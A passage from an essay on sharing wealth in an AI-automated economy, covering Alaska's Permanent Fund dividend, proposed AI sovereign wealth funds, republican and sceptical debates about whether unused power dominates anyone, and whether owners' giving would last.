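Capital flight may be a bigger problem. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year and she reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months. Fast depreciation also makes it easier to leave, since owners must soon replace their machines and can do so in another country. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with the 5% to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general. A robot factory that needs no local workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

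Big countries can currently pressure tax havens into cooperating. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to uncooperative banks. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need worldwide coordination. They hope AI will make this easier by catching cheats faster, but they call this hope tenuous.

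Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, excluding the value that city land gets from the people around it. A tax can't take more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents dividends from a public fund, the Permanent Fund, since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the revenue from oil and mineral leases and royalties goes into the fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund was worth $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. That is about $150,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people due a dividend that year.

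The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) explains how state law calculates the payment. The fund's managers add up its net income *Y* over the last five years and take 21% of the total. Half of this goes to the *N* eligible residents in equal parts:

$$\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 + Y_4 + Y_5)}{N}$$

Residents as a group therefore receive about 52.5% of an average year's income, and the averaging smooths out bad years in the markets. An earlier version of the dividend would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the United States Supreme Court ruled that this violated newer residents' right to equal protection.

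In 2016 the formula produced about $1.36 billion, and the legislature approved it. Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget shortfall, vetoed about half and left $696 million. Legislators needed a three-quarters majority to override him. They met in July but didn't vote on an override, so residents received $1,022 each, roughly half what they had expected. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was "by far" his hardest decision as governor, but that it was necessary if there were to be dividends in future.

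State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution says the fund's income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should have moved automatically, leaving the governor nothing to veto. The court disagreed, because Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a special purpose. Its framers wanted each year's politicians to stay in charge of spending. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out. The court concluded that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

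Alaska's dividend has lost out to other state spending. The formula is still in state law, but lawmakers have set the amount as they see fit since 2016, according to Chilkat Valley News. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the lowest since 2020. In 2026 the formula would have paid roughly $3,800, according to News From The States, but residents got $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Paying the full dividend would have cost about $1.7 billion more, which exceeds the $1.4 billion that Alaska recently spent on its education department. The fund now pays for over half of the state's operations, so a larger dividend means worse services, new taxes or less in savings.

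So Alaskans have a right to an equal share of whatever the politicians vote for. The constitution protects the capital but not the payment. If a private donor had halved the payment in 2016, Alaskans could only have complained. As it was, they had a legislature that could override the cut, a court that heard their case, and regular elections. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay the full amount. None of this has brought back the formula. Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026), introduced at the governor's request, would amend the constitution to require a dividend. It went to the Senate's finance committee in January 2026.

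Voters do seem to have some influence. Chilkat Valley News reports that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. This influence is slightly uncomfortable because it looks a little like patronage, with lawmakers being more generous when they want votes.

The 2016 cut does fairly well on Pettit's tough-luck test. It applied equally to every resident, including the governor's supporters, and he had a public reason for it. A poor Alaskan might still object that losing $1,000 hurts her much more than a surgeon, and that the state, which has no income tax, could have collected more from the surgeon.

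Most people could also live without these sums. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) quotes an Anchorage financial adviser who suggested spending a third, saving a third and splurging with the rest. In a fully automated economy, people would depend on such payments for nearly all their income, and a veto like Walker's could cut that income almost in half.

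### Proposals for AI wealth in 2026

American politicians are now proposing similar funds for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has the most ambitious plan. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, which they would pay by handing over half their shares. They would hand over shares in proportion to those already outstanding, which seems to mean that the public would get half of a founder's special voting shares as well as half of the ordinary ones. Unlike Meade, Sanders wants the state to use its votes. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would try to block decisions that hurt the public.

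Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises a payout of 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which would cover this. But the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from company dividends. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't yet make a profit.

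His office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the government won't. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the loss would still hurt anyone relying on the dividend. The bill would also authorise Congress to appropriate the payout each year, which leaves it open to the same political competition as Alaska's dividend.

Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News said the plan would drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. The bill has rules to stop companies from avoiding the levy by moving their headquarters. A levy on existing shares also discourages investment less than a yearly tax, if investors believe it will happen only once. But new companies would owe half their shares as soon as they reached $200 million in AI sales, and a founder could avoid that by starting the company abroad.

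In the October blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Alaska's and Norway's. One difference is that an oil company that dislikes the terms can't leave and take the oil with it.

Other proposals are more modest. In June, President Trump floated giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, which he told reporters would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the federal government a 5% stake. OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund, and Amodei has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income, according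 to Roll Call. He mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. A 5% stake would bring in money but few votes, so it is much closer to UBI than to Sanders's plan. Roll Call wrote in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Could the state become the master?

The main objection to all these schemes is that they replace a rich patron with a more dangerous one, the government. A government that paid everyone's income, regulated AI companies, owned half of them and controlled the police would be far more powerful than any philanthropist.

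Part of the reply is that a universal payment is hard to use to punish a particular person. The AI owner in the society of one hundred could cut off one critic and keep paying the other 98. A government legally required to pay everyone the same amount would have to break the law to do that, or cut everyone's payment and face them at the next election. This is a reason to prefer equal payments to means-tested ones, which give officials many more chances to decide that a particular person doesn't qualify.

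Power is also easier to contest when several people have to agree before anyone can use it. Walker could halve the dividend but couldn't choose who lost it, and legislators and judges each had a chance to stop him. (The philosopher Thomas Simpson doubts that popular control can ever be enough, because the people who share control could together dominate any one of them.) If individuals own the capital, the state can withhold even less, and critics of the government have their own money for lawyers and newspapers.

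All this assumes that the owners of AI haven't captured the state. If they have, a UBI would last only as long as they wanted it to, since they could have the legislature repeal it. A public fund might even make things worse. Under Sanders's bill, anyone who could influence four of the seven commissioners would control half the votes in every large AI company. The bill guards against this by limiting each party to four seats and imposing conflict-of-interest rules, but it still gives seven people a great deal of power.

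A public stake in AI companies could weaken regulation even if nobody bribes the commissioners. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the public to hold a stake as insurance against regulation. A government that receives billions from AI profits has a reason to protect those profits, and so do voters who each receive $1,000. Sanders hopes that public shareholders would refuse harmful developments, but doing so might cost them money.

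Individual shares are harder to capture because they have millions of owners, but somebody still has to keep the register of who owns what, and an elite that controlled the courts could ignore it. Only the off switch would work without a court's help, and only while its owner kept hold of it. Trammell and Patel point out that a state or elite with an obedient robot army could suppress a revolt without any popular support. They also argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, not only because they are needed to produce them, so they might keep some political influence after their labour lost its value. A society that relied on this threat to restrain its elite would have to accept some risk that people would carry it out.

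Like the legal limits that republicans want, these rights are easier to secure early. Trammell and Ho expect technology to keep adding ways to share control over machines, but warn that the number of politically feasible ways may start to fall. In Alaska, voters protected the fund's principal in 1976, before most of the oil money arrived, and politicians have been unable to spend it since. The voters left the payout to be settled later.

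## Is power that is never used still a wrong?

Taxing an AI owner's capital or sharing it out has costs, so if he would have kept paying everyone anyway, it's reasonable to ask what people get in return. Republican theorists say they get freedom, because they are no longer in his power. Sceptics think a power that is never used takes nothing from anybody, so the recipients would be bearing those costs for protection they didn't need.

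### What a patron's power costs

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, both leading sceptics, agree that it is usually bad to be in someone's power, but they think this is because powerful people tend to interfere. On their view, possible interference makes you less free in proportion to its probability, so a very unlikely interference hardly matters.

Suppose a woman receives 20,000 a year from an AI owner, and each year there is a 1% chance that he will withhold it. Her expected loss is

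$$p \times L = 0.01 \times 20{,}000 = 200$$

a year. If that is the whole cost of depending on him, she should prefer his gift, which is worth 19,800 on average, to a legal guarantee of 19,700. Real patrons may be more or less reliable than this, but suppose the 1% is exactly right. Many people would still take the guarantee, and a sceptic can accept some of their reasons.

One reason is that losing 20,000 once is worse than losing 200 a hundred times. If her total income is 25,000 and every halving of it would hurt her equally, she should be willing to pay about 400 a year, twice the expected loss, to insure against the 1% risk of losing 20,000.

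It also matters whether other people lose their payments at the same time. If 99 people each had a separate patron, about one of them would lose 20,000 in a typical year, and the other 98 could replace it by contributing 204 each. If they all had one patron, who would stop paying everyone at once, each person's expected loss would still be 200 a year, but in the year he stopped, nobody would have anything to contribute.

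The 1% risk may also be low only because she does nothing to provoke interference. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, stress that the relevant probability is the chance of interference if she tries to do something. Suppose that campaigning for a tax on data centres would raise the risk to 30%. Campaigning would then have an extra expected cost of 5,800 a year, and she would be less free to do it even if she never tried and the payments never stopped.

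Sceptics also count combinations of actions. The recipient can insult the owner, and she can collect next year's payment, but she probably can't do both. Someone who flatters her master to keep him friendly has lost every combination that includes being rude to him. Sceptics therefore don't have to say that flattery has made her free, the conclusion Pettit found absurd in Berlin's view.

The formula misses one harm that can occur even when the owner is certain never to interfere. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe a wife whose husband has the legal power to stop her taking a job. She is sure he would never use it, but employers aren't, so they don't try to recruit her. She expects this, so she doesn't train for the work. Even if employers do trust the husband, she may not know that they do. Schools, in turn, may not know what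 she knows about the employers, so they may not invite her to enrol.

An AI patron could have the same effect. A bank might refuse a recipient a 30-year loan because it trusts the patron less than she does. The patron's power would then make her worse off, even though the patron never uses it and she sees no chance of that changing. This seems to refute the claim that domination matters only through the probability of interference, but not the broader sceptical view that it matters only through its consequences, since missing out on a job or a house is a consequence.

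### The gentle giant

Testing whether unused power is wrong apart from its consequences requires a case where it has none. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overwhelm everyone around him but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer is willing to say that the giant dominates his neighbours, but denies that the giant makes them any less free.

The philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argued in "Freedom from Fear" (2007) that we should care about how probable an interference is, and that it is a mistake to guard against mere possibilities. Almost any interference is possible, and preventing one often means giving something up. Carter and Shnayderman mention that a city could put barriers at every pedestrian crossing to make it impossible for drivers to run people over. Cities don't do this because the barriers would be expensive and few drivers hit anyone.

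Carter and Shnayderman mainly criticize a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which holds that the easy possibility of interference is enough to make someone unfree, however improbable the interference is. They apply it to Mark, who naps in a house where his wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as easily as a slaveholder could stop a slave from napping. If possibility is all that counts, Mark is as unfree as the slave. Stranger still, he would lose no further freedom if she actually stabbed him, because he had none left.

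They also object that the theory can't distinguish between people who face very different levels of danger. The USA Patriot Act gave the American government new powers over everyone in the country, including Joe, a white Christian who works in insurance in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. On List and Valentini's theory, the Act reduces their freedom equally. On the same theory, an AI owner with the legal right to stop anyone's payment would pose the same threat to his golf partner as to a woman campaigning against him.

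Republicans can avoid most of this. Mark's wife would probably go to prison, so she can't interfere with impunity, whereas an owner who stops giving breaks no law. Pettit also distinguishes two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* the owner to cut you off, which is an ability he has today, like being able to swim. Or it may be possible *that* somebody will one day acquire such a power over you. Pettit thinks only the first is domination. The second is a risk, and people should worry about it in proportion to its probability.

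Pettit accuses Kolodny of confusing the two. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny says republicans object to a kind master merely because "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Pettit answers that they object to the power the master has in this world. Since Pettit also counts the probability of interference as a reason to worry, he can agree that Musa has much more to worry about than Joe.

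That answers the objection that republicans worry about things that happen only in imaginary worlds. But the giant's strength is also a fact about this world, and we still need a reason to think it wrongs anyone.

On Kolodny's own view, people can object to being set beneath others, but the giant's neighbours have no such complaint. As Pettit describes the view, a difference in power makes someone inferior only if the people involved respond to it in some way. The stronger party might use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker party might submit to it. The giant does nothing with his strength, and his neighbours needn't think about him. Few philanthropists are so unobtrusive. An owner who enjoys being the person everybody thanks would be endorsing his position even if he never threatened anyone.

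Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about organisations. Kolodny says it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body, so a faceless foundation could completely control someone's income without making her its inferior. Pettit thinks a foundation can dominate people just as an individual can. Pettit's republican view seems better, since it makes little difference to a woman who has lost her income whether a person or a committee took it away.

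Pettit thinks people have the power to interfere only if they know that they could, so a giant who doesn't know his own strength dominates nobody. Suppose an heir doesn't know that an old contract allows her to stop everyone's payments. On Pettit's view, she starts to dominate the recipients on the day her lawyer tells her. That makes sense if domination is about what someone can choose to do, but it is odd from the recipients' side, because the only change for them is a higher risk of losing their payments.

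A patron's unused power is also easier to get rid of than my neighbour's unused strength. The giant can't stop being large, but an owner can give up his power by signing a document. Carter and Shnayderman describe what it would take, on their view, for a slave to be virtually as free as anyone else. The master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell him, give him away, or die without arranging for his freedom. Yet she would also have to refuse to free him during her lifetime. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

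The same puzzle arises for an owner who says he will never stop paying. If he is certain of this, he loses nothing by making an irrevocable commitment, so his refusal to make one suggests that he can imagine changing his mind. He might have a good reason, such as wanting to be able to move the money to people who need it more, but then he is still planning to stop paying somebody.

For real owners, then, sceptics and republicans will often recommend the same thing. Kramer says that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely should usually try "to minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place". The two sides disagree when removing the power would take a large sacrifice and the risk is very small. In that case, I think the sceptics are right that the giant has done nothing wrong. His neighbours might still reasonably prefer to live somewhere without a giant, but I doubt they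 should give up much to do so.

### Who restrains the people?

If republican freedom is impossible, people shouldn't give up anything to get it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that it is impossible, because any group strong enough to restrain a master could become a master itself. A state that can stop an AI owner from abusing his power could also abuse its own. Republicans reply that the people restrain the state by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. But a people strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. Nobody else is left to restrain the people, and republicans can't rely on the people's goodwill, because they deny that a master's kindness makes anyone free.

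Simpson illustrates this with a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together are. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since he will suffer if either changes her mind. In a second version, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, even though two masters would now have to change their minds instead of one. He would be wise to stay on good terms with all of them, and republicans usually treat the need to ingratiate yourself as a sign that you aren't free.

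A more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of a group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He can defend himself against one attacker but not against a crowd. If everyone in the village came to sincerely reject caste, and he drew water without a thought of danger, most people would say he had become free. But only the villagers' beliefs would have changed, and by republican standards a change in beliefs can't free anyone. By those standards, even a society of saints would be full of domination, because its members could always join forces against one person.

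Simpson has two answers to the reply also made to Kolodny, that a crowd has no power until it gets organised. First, groups can often do things before they organise. If holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and could save him by forming a human chain, it would be wrong to say that they are unable to save him until they have linked arms. Second, the reply has a consequence that republicans would find unacceptable. If unorganised groups have no power, the people have no power to resist the state, because they haven't organised a rebellion either. So each individual is dominated either way, by the people if they can control the state and by the state if they can't.

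Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on civic virtue, including citizens' willingness to leave one another alone. Someone who trusts AI owners might welcome this conclusion, because depending on one more person's goodwill may not seem very alarming if we already depend on the goodwill of millions.

But it matters how many people would have to turn against you. Suppose each of 100 neighbours independently has a 1% chance of wanting to attack you, and a successful attack takes ten of them. The chance of enough attackers is less than one in a million, though real mobs are more dangerous than this because people copy each other. If one owner can do the same damage alone, and he also has a 1% chance of wanting to, the risk is 1%. This is a good reason to fear the owner more than the neighbours, but it is a sceptic's reason because it relies entirely on probability.

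### When a group has power

Republicans have tried to answer Simpson without relying on probability. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) argue that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members can act together as soon as they want to. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and they have some obvious way to arrange a time and place. Neither is likely to find out what the other wants, because asking a neighbour to help mug someone is risky. Lovett and Pettit say that such a pair could come to dominate her but doesn't yet.

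The restaurant diners who would back anyone throwing out a homeless man are different, because they are already in a position to act. In Lovett and Pettit's example, the white customers of a café in the early 20th-century American South are also in that position, and they dominate a black newcomer even if they all carry on drinking their coffee.

The same conditions explain how the people can control a government without dominating one another. In a healthy democracy, someone who protests an abuse of power can expect many others to join in or at least approve. Someone who proposes attacking a random citizen can't expect that support. So the people are ready to act against the government but not against the jogger.

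This answer is convincing for strangers in a park, but less so for the slave with three kind masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that if the masters could easily get organised, he might have good reason to fear and defer to them. They say he still isn't dominated, because the power he fears is one the masters don't yet have. That may be correct, but he would have to behave the same way whether the masters had the power or could get it through a short conversation. His complaint now depends on how likely that conversation is, so the theory again relies on probability.

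Ingham and Lovett use game theory to say more precisely when a group can interfere. In their model, a person who gains *v* from stopping someone's choice and loses *c* by doing so will interfere whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Two people who must act together may not interfere, even if *v* is greater than *c* for both. Suppose a critic lives on money from two AI owners, and they can silence her only if both cut her off. Each owner gains 5 if she is silenced and loses 2 in bad publicity if he cuts her off. The table gives the first owner's payoff and then the second's.

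| | Second owner cuts her off | Second owner keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| First owner cuts her off | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| First owner keeps paying | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If each owner expects the other to cut her off, both will do it and gain 3. But if each expects the other to keep paying, both will keep paying, even if silencing her is worth 500 to them, because an owner who acts alone loses 2 and achieves nothing. Ingham and Lovett say that owners stuck in this second pattern lack the ability to silence her, however much they want to. A crowd faces another difficulty, because if the job takes only ten people out of a thousand, everyone can hope that someone else will do it.

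Two owners who can contact each other should be able to get out of the second pattern quickly. A million recipients who want to resist the owners would find it much harder, since each of them risks her income by going first. So in an AI economy, the better the defence against Simpson explains why crowds don't dominate individuals, the more reason there is to doubt that a crowd can control a few rich people. Elections, parties and a free press help, because they let people find out what others think and act together. But Lovett and Pettit warn that citizens may stop caring about abuses if somebody has bought them off with "bread and circuses". A generous owner might do this without meaning to.

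Ingham and Lovett also answer the objection that anyone might turn out to be a maniac. Your housemate could hold you captive if he didn't mind going to prison. They say we can ignore this possibility if nobody would act differently if it became common knowledge that he isn't that sort of person. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) People already behave as though housemates aren't kidnappers, so nothing would change. But if it became common knowledge that a certain slaveholder would never bother to cross the lawn and order a punishment, his slaves could stop trying to please him. We therefore can't ignore the possibility that he would order one, so he dominates them. The husband in their earlier example dominates his wife for the same reason.

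This test is more useful than asking whether interference is possible, and it doesn't reduce to asking how probable interference is. By this test, the gentle giant doesn't seem to dominate anyone. If everybody already knows that he will never harm them, and knows that everybody else knows, then making it common knowledge changes nothing. Pettit, by contrast, thinks people can complain about power however unlikely it is to be used. Ingham and Lovett still count kind masters as dominators, because in practice a master's kindness is never known that widely or that securely.

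I think Simpson's argument therefore fails as a proof that everyone is always dominated, though it shows that republicans can't treat all reliance on goodwill as servitude. They need to distinguish groups that are able to act from groups that might become able to, and the line is blurry. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, similarly concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but its protection requirement is too vague to be sure. The vagueness matters less for an AI owner who can stop payments without coordinating with anyone. Unless it is common knowledge that he would never stop them, people have reason to act with his power in mind.

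### Do people mind who decides?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to intuitions about examples involving slaves and giants. Experiments can at least show whether people want control for its own sake or only for what it gets them.

People who keep control may do so only because they expect to do better that way. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment with students in Zurich. In each pair, one player could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a partner. More effort was costly but made success more likely. The first player had to state the lowest effort she would accept from her partner in order to hand over control. At that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

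Each of these options amounts to a lottery, with some chance of a good payoff and some chance of a bad one. The researchers later offered the same players the same lotteries without any decision attached, and measured how much sure money each lottery was worth to them. If the players had cared only about outcomes, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. On average, though, players would give up control only for a lottery worth about 17% more than the one they got by keeping it. A large majority of the players put some value on control itself, and they valued it more when the stakes were higher.

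In later experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued control much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on it, while teams that argued about their decisions valued it very highly. So the Zurich figure doesn't hold in every setting.

The Zurich players' motives are also unclear. They may have enjoyed choosing, enjoyed having power over their partners, whose pay also depended on the choice, or disliked letting someone else determine their own pay. *Freedom, Power and Interference*, by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, describes an experiment designed to separate these motives. They define freedom as your own preferences affecting your outcome, power as your preferences affecting someone else's outcome, and interference as someone else's preferences affecting yours. They found that people valued decision rights mainly because they disliked interference,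 and much less because they liked freedom or power.

That is closer to what republicans care about than a general love of choosing would be. But in both experiments, somebody else actually decided for a player who gave up control, so neither tested how people feel about a power that goes unused. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice between a payment nobody can cancel and a slightly larger one that a partner could cancel, where the partner is known to have never cancelled one. A sceptic should predict that nearly everyone will take the larger payment once they believe the partner's record.

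*Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), by Catherine Thomas, Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment in Kenya on dignity, which is nearer to the relational view. The researchers gave cash to 565 people in poor settlements in Nairobi and randomly varied how they described it. Some recipients heard that the money was meant to relieve poverty, which is how large African cash programmes usually present their payments. Others heard that it would help them pursue their own goals, and a third group heard that it would help them support the people around them and advance their community together. Everyone then chose between videos that taught business skills and videos that were just for fun.

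Compared with the message about poverty, both other messages made recipients more confident in themselves and more hopeful about moving up in life. Only the community message significantly reduced the stigma they felt and led more of them to choose the business videos. In a separate study, that message didn't make donors less willing to contribute.

The standard message is a much politer version of the letter from Anderson's State Equality Board, so it is useful to know that a few sentences can make a difference. But the researchers measured these effects in a single session, and a better message might matter less to someone who has lived on the payments for ten years. The messages also gave recipients no more control over the money's source, so an AI owner could adopt the best wording tested in Nairobi without giving up any power.

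None of these results proves a moral claim. People can want things they have no right to, and people used to a master may not mind having one. If the Zurich students had happily handed over every decision, Pettit wouldn't have concluded that slavery was acceptable. A sceptic can also accept that people dislike interference and still deny that an unused power wrongs them.

The experiments do support a claim about welfare. If people care who decides, leaving the decisions to someone else can make their lives go worse, at least on theories that count satisfied desires as part of welfare. The owner's gift of 20,000 was worth 19,800 after allowing for the 1% risk, but this gives even a sceptic a reason to put the loss at more than 200. If the woman receiving the gift felt about control as the average player in Zurich did, she would accept a guaranteed income of about 17,000 instead. That figure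 is unreliable, since a student's choices in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how people feel about their livelihoods. But if the true figure is anywhere near it, an owner who cares only about welfare could do more good by giving people somewhat less money and letting them control it.

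## Would the benevolence last?

Even if only welfare matters and unused power harms nobody, the owners still have to keep giving. If a recipient faces a constant 1% risk each year of losing the payments, the chance of keeping them for 69 years is only about half. Each owner might wait for the others to give, or fall behind rivals who give nothing. Owners might change their minds or leave everything to less generous heirs. They might also want something from other people, as well as wanting them to do well.

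### Nobles who would vote for a tax but won't give

Rich people can all want the poor to have more and still give them nothing. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble has the income of 10,000 peasants, so the nobles receive about 90% of all income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so doubling someone's income does them the same amount of good however rich they are.

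A penny therefore does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving the penny away only a hundredth as much as keeping it. He would favor a law that takes a penny from every noble, because it costs him the same penny but gives the peasants a thousand pennies, which he values at ten times what he loses.

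If all peasants have the same income, a noble's satisfaction with the state of the kingdom is

$$U = \ln(\text{his income}) + \ln(\text{a peasant's income})$$

The table counts a peasant's original income as 1.

| Share of nobles' income transferred | Each noble's income | Each peasant's income | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |

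The nobles most prefer a 45% tax, which gives the two groups equal total incomes. In Christiano's example, they vote for a 90% tax, but that rate leaves them about as satisfied as no tax. He thinks the argument supports rates of around 50%, but not rates high enough to eliminate billionaires.

He was disputing a claim by the libertarian economist David Friedman, who wrote that if almost everyone wants the hungry to eat, some kind soul will feed them without any help from politicians. (According to the research group Forethought, the first person to identify the problem with this was Friedman's father, Milton.)

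A noble would start giving on his own only if he cared about peasants 100 times more than he does, but he would still support at least a small tax if he cared nearly ten times less. These two levels of concern are a thousandfold apart because there are a thousand nobles. Between them, nobles vote for transfers but don't give on their own. In the society of one hundred, there is only one owner, so he can't leave the giving to anyone else. If he cared as much about himself as about the other 99 together, he would give away 4,010 and keep 5,000.

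That result depends on the owner getting less and less out of his own spending. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who never tire of some private good, such as running simulations of themselves. They also care very slightly about a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The example has $100 trillion to divide:

| Who controls the money | Spent on the shared good |
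|---|---|
| One ruler | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | Nothing |
| 10 billion people who agree to contribute | $99 trillion |

A sole owner avoids the nobles' free-rider problem, but he might still give nothing if his private ambitions always benefit from more resources. The ruler, for example, prefers his simulations to giving, and he has nobody to make a deal with.

Forethought's researchers found free riding surprisingly hard to prevent, though they had hoped superintelligence would let people solve the problem by contract. Someone might even modify himself to stop caring about the shared good so that he had no reason to pay for it. They favour spreading power widely and having an elected government collect the money, but they stress that this depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income whatever the gift achieves, and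 such people wouldn't give more just because others had agreed to match them.

Real rich people also differ a lot in how much they care, which is a reasonable objection to Christiano's example. A few exceptionally kind nobles in his kingdom could start giving without waiting for the rest, and this describes philanthropy today fairly well. But they would then be paying for something the other nobles enjoy for free, and getting poorer relative to those nobles.

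### An agreement among the owners

A small group of owners might enforce giving among themselves without a government. Forethought is pessimistic about social pressure partly because it works best in communities of only hundreds or thousands of people, but there may be even fewer AI owners. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which owners cooperate only with those who make a yearly gift, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

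Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year to each owner and the gift costs 10. An owner who gives ends up with 90. If he stops giving, he saves 10 but loses the 100 from cooperation, so even an owner who cares nothing for the recipients will keep giving.

But the owners could do better by all agreeing to drop the gift and carry on trading, which would leave each of them with 100. The recipients would lose everything, and the owners wouldn't need their consent. Trammell and Ho also worry about a shock, which might be an owner missing a payment after a market crash. The other owners can punish him and lose a good business partner, or excuse him and show everyone that owners who miss payments can expect forgiveness.

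Owners like Christiano's nobles would have less reason to renegotiate, because they prefer a world in which everybody gives. For them, the threat of losing business solves the free-rider problem much as a tax would. So the arrangement is most stable among owners who care somewhat about the recipients. It could survive a few owners who don't, but it would be at risk if such owners came to hold most of the capital.

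### Savers outgrow givers

People who give nothing might well end up owning most of the capital, because giving slows the growth of a fortune. Trammell and Patel argue that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything in a fully automated economy will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth.

Take two equal fortunes that both earn 20% a year. One owner keeps everything, and the other gives away 10% of his wealth each year. After 30 years the saver's fortune has grown 237-fold and the giver's tenfold, so the giver holds about 4% of their combined wealth. The return makes no difference to this. If the giver parts with a fraction *d* of his wealth each year, his share after *n* years is

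$$\frac{(1-d)^n}{1+(1-d)^n}$$

| Wealth given away each year | Giver's share after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 27% |
| 5% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.003% |

The giver is still ten times richer than when he started, and his yearly gifts have grown almost as much. But as a share of the two fortunes together, his gifts fall from 5% in the first year to less than half a percent in the thirtieth. If recipients need food and housing at fixed prices, they are doing better all the time. They may be falling behind, though, if they are bidding against the saver for land or want the latest medical treatments.

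Wars, spendthrift heirs and founders whose new companies overtake old fortunes now interrupt this process. Trammell and Patel think that AI might remove many of these interruptions. When machines do the work of entrepreneurs, their owners get the profits, and a family that spends its fortune may never be able to earn another.

Selection works much more slowly against owners who give very little. An owner who earns 20% a year on his wealth and gives away 1% of that income still has 49% of the combined fortunes after 30 years and about 16% after a thousand. After enormous growth, a gift that small could keep everyone at today's standard of living. So selection is a bigger threat to recipients who need a large share of the owners' wealth, as they would early in the transition or if the standard for "enough" kept rising.

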